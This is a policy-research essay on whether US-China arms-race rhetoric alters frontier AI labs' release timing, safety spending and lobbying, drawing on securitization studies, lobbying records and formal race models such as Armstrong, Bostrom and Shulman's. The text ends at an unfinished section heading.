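# Does Arms-Race Framing in AI Policy Change What AI Labs Do About Safety?

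## What race framing is and what would count as an effect

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win, so that slowing down counts as losing. In American policy the countries are nearly always the United States and China. Officials, think tanks and companies have used the framing since about 2017, and critics have warned for almost as long that it makes AI less safe. That warning mostly concerns decisions made by the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

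Cooperative framing describes AI risk as a danger rivals share, so that coordinating or slowing down together serves each of them. People can use it while accepting that countries compete. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for a "cartel" of leading states and firms. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, because even rivals lose when neither can verify what the other is building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is against a country's own interest, because it raises several risks and makes the opponent more likely to race too.

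Commercial rivalry is competition between companies for customers, staff and investment. It is separate from race framing and exists whatever governments say. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for the same customers even if China had no AI industry.

Many writers use "race" more loosely. In *Mainframes*, a study of news articles, the Georgetown University research centre CSET defines its "AI competition" frame as a race between two or more actors, which may be governments or companies, in military or other terms. Both a "battle for talent" and a "Sputnik Moment" count. This definition suits a survey of journalism, but it combines political rhetoric with commercial rivalry, and the two have to be separated to study the rhetoric's effect. The framing also need not be military. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who did much to spread it, disliked the term "arms race", partly because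 he thought it limiting or wrong to define AI as a weapon, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it. It can open the model to selected customers, offer it to everyone through an app or a paid interface, or publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A model released in this last way is called an open-weight model. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. These tests take time, much of it just before a release, when a lab in a hurry has the most reason to cut them short.

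### The framing in policy texts, 2017 to 2025

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that China must build a "first-mover advantage". China was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion RMB. The stated goals do not mention an opponent. The plan also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, and for AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025.

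Within months, Americans were describing the plan in stronger terms than its own. Schmidt, by then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a Washington audience in the *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) that under the plan China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The State Council had promised a lead in only *some* technologies by 2025. Later in the session Schmidt gave his own, milder forecast, which was rough parity in five years, "possibly", but Defense One's headline presented his summary of China's plan as his prediction. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that preceded the founding of NASA, and asked for national investment in research, saying "I don't care" whether the country got there out of fear or out of leadership.

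Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics that advised Congress and the president. It published its final report in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that it "must win" the AI competition with China. They recommended $40 billion of federal money for AI research as a "modest down payment". They also wrote about racing "together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines, but the partners they meant were allies.

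In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recorded that officials tied the rules to Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". But the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justifies them mainly by citing weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, though one official adds China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030. The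 policy looks like race framing put into law, but a government could also want to keep chips from a hostile army without believing in any race.

In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI strategy "Winning the Race". The strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens by describing AI as a race for "global dominance", and calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win, as America won the space race. The plan calls for federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding funding. It also calls for federal work on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), control of AI systems and evaluations, so it combines race framing with some safety research. It leaves the decision of whether and how to release an open-weight model "fundamentally up to the developer", so any effect of a text like this on a release would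 come through the lab's own choice.

Officials have used similar race language to support different policies, so you can't tell from an official's belief in the race which policy they will favour. Biden's officials used the race to justify keeping chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means a world that "runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, and argued for selling American chips to China.

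### Talk of a race and an actual race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the narrative of a race from an actual competitive race to develop AI, a distinction on which most later work relies. They treat each as a source of risk, citing incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They say the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, with industry groups competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing plans to lead. They also look for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration.

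Later writers have described the dangers of both the race itself and the narrative of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the risks of an actual race: less time to work out how to keep AI under human control, money and staff drawn away from safety research, more secrecy, and more difficulty getting Washington and Beijing to cooperate. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the *perception* of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a set of Cambridge essays similarly argues that the framing has power because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate.

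An AI race and race framing can each exist without the other. Companies could race hard while politicians ignored AI, and race framing would then not be the cause of any corner-cutting. If politicians instead described a race that the other country was not running, a lab that believed them might still hurry, and the framing would be the cause. Karl Mueller argues more generally about states, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even where the belief is false. Whether China is racing is therefore a separate question from whether the belief that it is changes what labs do.

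### Three outcomes and a test

If race framing changes what labs do about safety, the change should appear in at least one of three places.

- **Release timing:** when a lab releases a model, and how much of the planned testing it has finished by then.
- **Safety investment:** the money, staff, computing power and testing time that a lab gives to making models safe.
- **Lobbying:** what a lab asks governments for, such as preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on AI.

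If the critics are right, race framing should lead labs to release models earlier, invest less in safety and ask more often for lighter rules. But a lab that takes the Chinese threat seriously may also spend more on protecting its models from theft, and a careless researcher would count that as safety spending.

Such a change counts as an effect of race framing only if it came after the rhetoric, commercial rivalry does not explain it, and it would not have happened without the rhetoric. The first condition is easy to check and the third is the hardest, as a hypothetical case shows.

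Suppose a lab plans eight weeks of safety tests before a release. In week three the president gives a speech about beating China. In week four an American competitor launches a similar model and customers begin to switch. The lab stops testing at the end of week five and releases its model three weeks early. The effect of the speech is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done if the competitor had launched and the president had said nothing. If the lab would have stopped at five weeks anyway, the speech had no effect. If it would have tested for seven, the competitor's launch shortened testing by one week and the speech shortened it by two. An outside observer can't tell which happened from the dates, because they are the same in both cases.

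The competitor in this example is a realistic complication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition can weaken safety work without any government involvement. When one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases, and they often cut planned safety evaluations short. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions barely change. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks this kind of corner-cutting is already visible in the commercial sector. We would therefore expect commercial rivalry to produce the same hurried releases and thin testing that critics attribute to race framing, so anyone who blames the rhetoric has to show an effect beyond what rivalry explains.

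Nobody can observe what labs would have done without race rhetoric, so researchers have to estimate its effect indirectly. They can compare how labs respond to a competitor's launch in months with little political talk of a race and in months with a lot. They can also look for internal records in which managers give their reasons, or run an experiment that shows some people a race message and others a neutral one. An experiment can show that the message caused a difference, but the participants usually don't run labs. Comparing labs with one another is less informative because they all hear the same president. There is also no clean baseline period before race framing began. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, four years after China's 2017 AI plan, so it has never operated without race framing in the background.

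Foreign companies make it even harder to distinguish the effects of race framing from those of commercial competition. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks took it as proof of a competitive race between countries. R1 was also a cheap product that could win customers from American labs. If a lab sped up that month, it may have been responding to the politics or to the product, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

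### When the labs write the rhetoric

Race framing often came from the labs themselves or from people close to them. Schmidt was chairman of Google's parent company when he told Washington that its Sputnik moment had arrived. In the same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its sample of more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, CSET found that the Americans who most often used the competition frame to argue for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

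This raises the possibility of reverse causation. A company that has already decided to release quickly and resist regulation has a reason to tell officials that delay helps China. Its race talk and quick releases will then rise together, but the decision produced the talk. Commercial interest may also be a common cause of both the talk and the releases, which would produce the same pattern. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) makes the related charge that the belief that AI development is a race among states persists against contrary evidence and tends to serve "a narrow but powerful set of interests".

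It is hard to say how much of the rhetoric began with companies. Transformer gives the fullest account, but it is openly critical and draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so its agreement with the 2018 paper is not independent support. Transformer also grants that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. The day after the Action Plan appeared, the White House published a page of compliments from technology executives, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The page shows that the industry liked the plan, but it doesn't show that the industry shaped it.

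Race framing could influence labs even if they promote it themselves. Executives may persuade officials, who then loosen rules or offer contracts, and the new conditions may change what every lab does, including labs that never used the argument. Staff may also come to believe what their company tells Congress. In these cases, the framing results from the labs' interests and also affects their conduct. The effect on conduct would need separate evidence, such as a lab that changed its conduct after a policy change it had not asked for.

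Lobbying needs the most care of the three outcomes because a lab that tells the government America must beat China is using race framing and lobbying at once. Counting such statements as evidence that race framing goes with lobbying would measure the same thing twice. The useful evidence is whether a lab began to ask for something it had not wanted before, or stopped asking for regulation it had earlier supported.

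## Studies of policy texts

Most research on race framing examines public statements in speeches, hearings, government reports and companies' letters to officials. These texts are dated and easy to obtain, unlike records of a lab's release meetings. Securitization theory, from international relations, helps in interpreting them. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

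### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises the theory's parts, and a remark by Senator Ted Cruz shows how they fit together. Announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

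1. A speaker with authority makes a claim. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, so legislators and companies had reason to listen.
2. The speaker describes a threat to the survival of something the audience values. Cruz valued American leadership in AI and named China as the threat to it. He did not say that the country's survival depended on the outcome, so his remark fits this step only loosely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fits it exactly: he wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", as Transformer reports.
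3. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress as a whole did not enact the moratorium.
4. If the audience accepts, the government can take a measure that ordinary politics would not allow. The moratorium would have stopped states from making their own AI rules for a decade.

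An alarming speech is only an attempt at securitization until its audience accepts the claim. That acceptance shows that the speaker was persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the threat is real.

The theory covers events only up to the government's measure. To answer a question about labs, we also need to know whether the measure, or the speech itself, changes what a lab does about testing, spending or a release date.

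### Two ways of talking about security

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 "speech acts", meaning texts through which someone with standing tries to shape how others see AI. They selected a text only if it came through an established channel, such as an official document or public statement, and its author had power or recognised expertise. Their sources were US government bodies, American technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). To find government texts, they searched executive departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They deliberately included texts with nuanced or contradictory views.

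They then labeled passages using 30 labels, starting with a list drawn from the theory and adding more after a first reading. They applied "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times.

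Researchers use such patterns to distinguish threat-based from risk-based security language. Writers using threat-based language name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Those using risk-based language describe diffuse dangers that might arise later and call for monitoring, safety margins and rules. Race framing is a form of threat-based language because it has a named opponent.

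In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all labels and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. The commission's report also contained 696 references to China.

They attribute threat-based language to a belief that countries are competing for strategic advantage and to the habits of military and defence institutions. They argue that risk-based language comes from administrative agencies that use their existing regulatory tools to turn unusual worries into routine oversight. They also suggest that the president's politics may matter, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive.

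The authors warn that states that see AI as a contest may spend more on it, act with less caution and find agreements harder to reach. In an extreme case, a state might bomb a rival's data centres before the rival could finish a decisive system. They argue that security language can also make radical policies respectable, and point to a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. But they draw these consequences from earlier literature and their own reasoning, not from their coding of the texts. Counting uses of the word "adversary" could not show whether anyone became less careful.

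Twenty-five hand-picked texts are enough to show that American institutions use both kinds of language and that some documents differ greatly. They are too few to estimate how common either kind is, or to separate the influence of an institution from that of a president. The executive order and the commission's report differ in author, administration and purpose. An executive order tells agencies what rules to make, so it is expected to have more to do with regulation. Long documents also contribute more labels to the pooled totals than short ones. The study does not list the 25 texts or report whether a second person independently assigned the same labels, and no frontier lab wrote any of the texts it discusses.

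### From words to conduct

Abiri, a law professor, calls the bargain implied in Cruz's remark the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the belief that a state should put off regulation until its lead is secure, because each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk.

Accepting lighter rules in exchange for speed makes sense only if a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

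Abiri disputes all of them. As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports results from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri also disputes that rules are a burden, arguing that clear regulation reduces uncertainty and attracts investment, but acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation would harm security by spreading tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and would end with the deployment of systems nobody can control.

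This is a good argument against the bargain, but it isn't evidence that labs act on it. The shrinking lead could even have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks the winner takes everything has more reason to hurry when the gap is two points than when it is nine.

Abiri's examples of conduct are acts of governments. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the White House called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about the Chinese government's motives is circumstantial, because its deliberations are closed. The countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety committed only to meeting again.

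The evidence on companies is mostly what they asked governments for, and classifying those requests by their rhetoric alone can miss some of their content. Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House supported American "dominance" in AI and asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment. It also asked that federal agencies be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system", which is a request for more government testing.

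In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a study of military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) get closer to a decision about safety by asking what level of danger people agree to accept. A risk threshold is the level above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the accepted risks of everyday life. He wanted society, not engineers, to decide what was acceptable. Engineers who build critical equipment still use numerical limits. The strictest of four common grades allows a safety function to fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed.

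Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have used claims about an arms race and existential danger to replace numerical limits with much vaguer promises, such as a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". They say that companies also test general capabilities when they should test particular systems in their intended use. The nuclear comparison supports their complaint, but it complicates the idea that races make people careless, because Starr's generation set numerical limits during a real arms race.

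Khlaaf and Myers West's best example of conduct is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. By their account, it chose capability tests over established safety methods and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But they quote no official who chose the weaker tests because of China, and the task force may have lacked good methods for evaluating general-purpose models. They also point out that there was no agreed threshold for such models, so "lowered" has to mean lower than for other military equipment.

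The paper also discusses the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. This is evidence that armies field poorly tested systems, but a technological race with China doesn't plausibly explain it. Pentagon procurement is also only indirectly related to a lab's public releases. The paper connects the two by arguing that military standards set precedents for civilian ones, which may well happen but would take years to observe.

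### Who spread the race account

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper with Cave distinguished the AI race from talk of one. In a 2025 working paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of a contest between America and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. He says many of its promoters gain from it through investments, looser rules and influence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the working paper at length.

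He adds that the existing race to AGI "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If he is right, commercial rivalry alone may explain hurried releases, and race framing would affect lobbying far more than release dates.

Transformer's article is based on a paper whose co-authors include Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. It arranges advertisements, testimony, essays and company submissions by date and sets them beside what each speaker wanted or later received. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8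 billion in 2024.

The sequence is consistent with the idea that companies used race framing to sell AI, but the department may also have bought more AI because it had become more useful. The article does not compare these companies with contractors that kept quiet about China. It also gives no rule for selecting statements, so it can show that prominent companies spread the race account, but not what share of such statements came from them.

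Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which the article lists among the bodies that appear to have shaped Biden's approach to China. The article criticises that approach, so the funding does little to explain its conclusions.

Much of the apparent consensus goes back to one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Transformer and other publications draw on. Abiri cites *The Most Dangerous Fiction* for the claim that powerful interests sustain the Regulation Sacrifice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the same work's conclusion that "US-associated actors" built nearly all of the narrative. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

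### Counts of hearings, comments and news

Systematic counts would reduce the dependence on chosen examples, but few exist. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. It mentions an analysis of news coverage that proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster technological progress is good in itself), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. None of the four is about a contest between countries. CSET did count race language, but its sample of articles ends in 2019.

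*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which uses partly automated methods to identify frames in the news, notes that studies of large samples usually measure only broad topics or whether the tone is positive or negative. Neither measure would detect race framing, however large the sample. An optimistic article about American leadership and an alarming one about Chinese progress would get opposite tone scores, though both describe a race.

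Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach labelled passages of one to six lines and found three recurring beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism". For example, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Leach reports that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, which is inconsistent with the 21 witnesses given elsewhere in the paper. The paper does not report how often anyone mentioned a race.

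The examples are still useful because they show how many different things get classified as nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation, which treats China as a bad model rather than a competitor. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the AI industry to a gold rush when he explained why he did not expect a pause in development. People join gold rushes to make money, so one of the clearest statements in the hearings about why nobody would slow down concerned commercial rivalry.

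The largest recent collection of texts is the public comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted 10,068 submissions and used AI to extract their recommendations into a searchable database. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, in *The People Have Spoken*, combined close reading with automated language analysis to compare what technology companies, universities and civil society groups wanted. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared the comments with the White House's priorities. These projects cover policy preferences more than the arguments people used for them. Transformer's figures on race language cover only OpenAI's submission, which it found mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy proposal.

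Still, the government had invited that sort of language by asking for comments under an executive order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" in AI. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) repeated that America "is, and must remain, the global leader". Google's submission quoted the order's phrase about "global AI dominance". Companies that want something from an official will use the official's vocabulary whether or not they believe it. A better test would compare these submissions with what the same companies told governments that had not asked about dominance.

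### Security language that supports caution

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that the threat a speaker names can be AI, which is the main objection to treating security language as a danger in itself. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice that called for international governance of catastrophic risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization, in which the aim is to protect humanity rather than one country. In practice it is close to cooperative framing.

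Even a narrow concern for national security can make AI safer. A government worried about biological weapons might require labs to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect other countries as well. A government worried about Chinese theft might require labs to secure their models' parameters, which would also help keep terrorists from getting them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up biological weapons programmes out of self-interest before they negotiated a treaty against them. Officials can also use security language to restrict research outright.

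Congress provides many mixed cases. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators, like the officials who disagreed over chip exports, use the race to justify very different policies. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing whose full title ends "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). According to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, members of both parties insisted on American leadership but also asked how to balance speed against safety. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by the analyst Peter Wildeford, lists both the great-power race with China and "existential safety" among the challenges the hearing revealed. Classifying the hearing by its title would therefore miss the members' concern with safety.

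The objection refutes the broad claim that security language makes people less careful. It is weaker against the narrower claim about race framing, in which slowing down counts as losing. Cases that combine security language with race framing are harder to judge. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He thus gave one reason for strict safeguards and another to continue development, but the testimony doesn't show which weighed more in Anthropic's decisions.

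There are also reasons to doubt that language about shared danger would prevail. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, studied earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to all of humanity and concluded that these attempts failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. Khlaaf and Myers West are suspicious of such language because, in their view, talk of existential danger has helped AI companies take over decisions about acceptable risk.

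### Decisions that leave no public text

These researchers read documents that officials, witnesses and company policy teams wrote for an audience. None of them observed a decision inside a lab, and the people who set release dates may not be the ones who wrote the documents and may have different reasons. OpenAI could have sent the White House the same submission, with its 30 or more mentions of China, in any of three situations. Its managers might have believed in the race and cut testing short. They might have thought the race a useful argument for data centres and looser copyright rules, and tested for as long as they would have anyway. Or they might have believed in the race and spent extra months protecting their models from theft.

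A lab that drops a planned test has little reason to announce it, so the decisions that matter most here are the least likely to appear in public texts. Researchers could use the same coding methods on release memos, board minutes and messages between safety staff and managers, labelling each reason given for a deadline, such as a rival company, a customer, an investor or China. If those documents rarely mentioned China, that would be strong evidence against an effect of arms-race framing on release timing, even if the company often mentioned China in Washington.

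## Formal models of how belief in a race lowers safety

Even without release memos, researchers can work out how a belief could change a lab's decision. They write down what a lab wants, knows and can choose, then calculate what it would do. This shows which beliefs would have to change before a lab took less care, but it can't prove that any real lab behaves that way.

### The race in *Racing to the Precipice*

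Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

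A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which is how much it dislikes the rival winning. A team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader's safety level is *s*, and its lead is the difference between the two capabilities.

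1. The follower can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then *s* × (1 − enmity).
2. It can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It then wins, with an expected payoff of almost *s* − lead.
3. Overtaking pays if *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ enmity.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if the ratio is above 1.

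In the expression that Armstrong and colleagues give, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 result in a safety level of 0.5 for the leader, so the race ends in disaster half the time. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and 0.36 from standing aside. Doubling enmity to 0.8 or halving the lead to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.25.

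Those figures are for one particular lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 35% when enmity is 0.4 and 59% when it is 0.8.

### What rhetoric could change

In this model, a speech could change the enmity between teams, the lead a team thinks it has, and the prize it expects, but it can't change how capable a team is.

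Enmity is the obvious factor. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the leader's safety level, because the leader sets that level by working out how much risk the follower would take. If a senator's speech makes the managers of a leading American lab more hostile to China, the lab's safety level does not change. It falls if the speech also makes the Chinese follower more hostile, or makes the Americans think it has. The leader's own enmity matters only if the leader could lose the race through bad luck.

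The leader's belief about the size of its lead affects safety more directly. Suppose the true lead is 0.2, but officials persuade the leader that it is only 0.1. With enmity at 0.4, the leader cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.25. It wins, but it would also have won with safety at 0.5, so it gains nothing from the extra danger.

The prize has no term of its own because the paper fixes the value of winning at 1. It can be put back by writing enmity as a fraction:

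enmity = (value of winning − value of the rival's win) ÷ (value of winning − value of disaster)

If the follower values winning at 10, the rival's win at 6 and disaster at 0, enmity is 0.4. A speaker could double it by convincing the follower that winning is worth 30, or that the rival's win is worth only 2. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, is an example of the second. Cooperative framing could lower enmity. If the follower comes to value disaster at −10, enmity falls to 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose total safety.

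*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which builds on the 2013 model, mostly uses the word "competition" instead of "race" because its authors worry that their wording could encourage a race narrative.

### When knowing about a rival helps

Much race rhetoric consists of claims about how close the other side is, so it matters whether better information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

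| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but which of the other two columns is safer varies. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close, even if both teams are strong.

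The 2013 model also assumes that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. Its players are two states, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a higher score produces a win. With a margin of 0.1, the state with the higher score wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. The 2013 model is the limit in which decisiveness is infinite.

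Public knowledge of states' capabilities looks safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chances, states that know they are far apart have little reason to do it. States that know only their own capability can't tell that the contest is lopsided, so they stay tempted for longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot one example, with enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (how little the outcome depends on luck) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Higher decisiveness also generally makes races more dangerous. A politician who says that whoever gets there first will rule the world is making a claim about decisiveness, and listeners who believe it have more reason to cut corners.

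One of their historical examples is a mistaken belief about a foreign rival. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". Washington learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, while the United States had 40. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that a rival was close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. The model predicts the least safety when a rival is publicly known to be close, which is the situation Schmidt described when he told his Washington audience in 2017 that they faced a Sputnik moment.

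These are illustrations, though, chosen because they fit. A country can build missiles faster without building them less carefully, and the paper doesn't measure whether the satellite programme dropped any precautions. The atomic bomb is a closer example. American scientists went ahead with the Trinity test although some of them still worried about Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, and uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason for hurrying. Einstein said later that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have "done nothing for the bomb". That is good evidence that a false belief about another country can start a dangerous project, but weaker evidence about how such a belief affects the care people take in running one.

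### Waiting for a safer version

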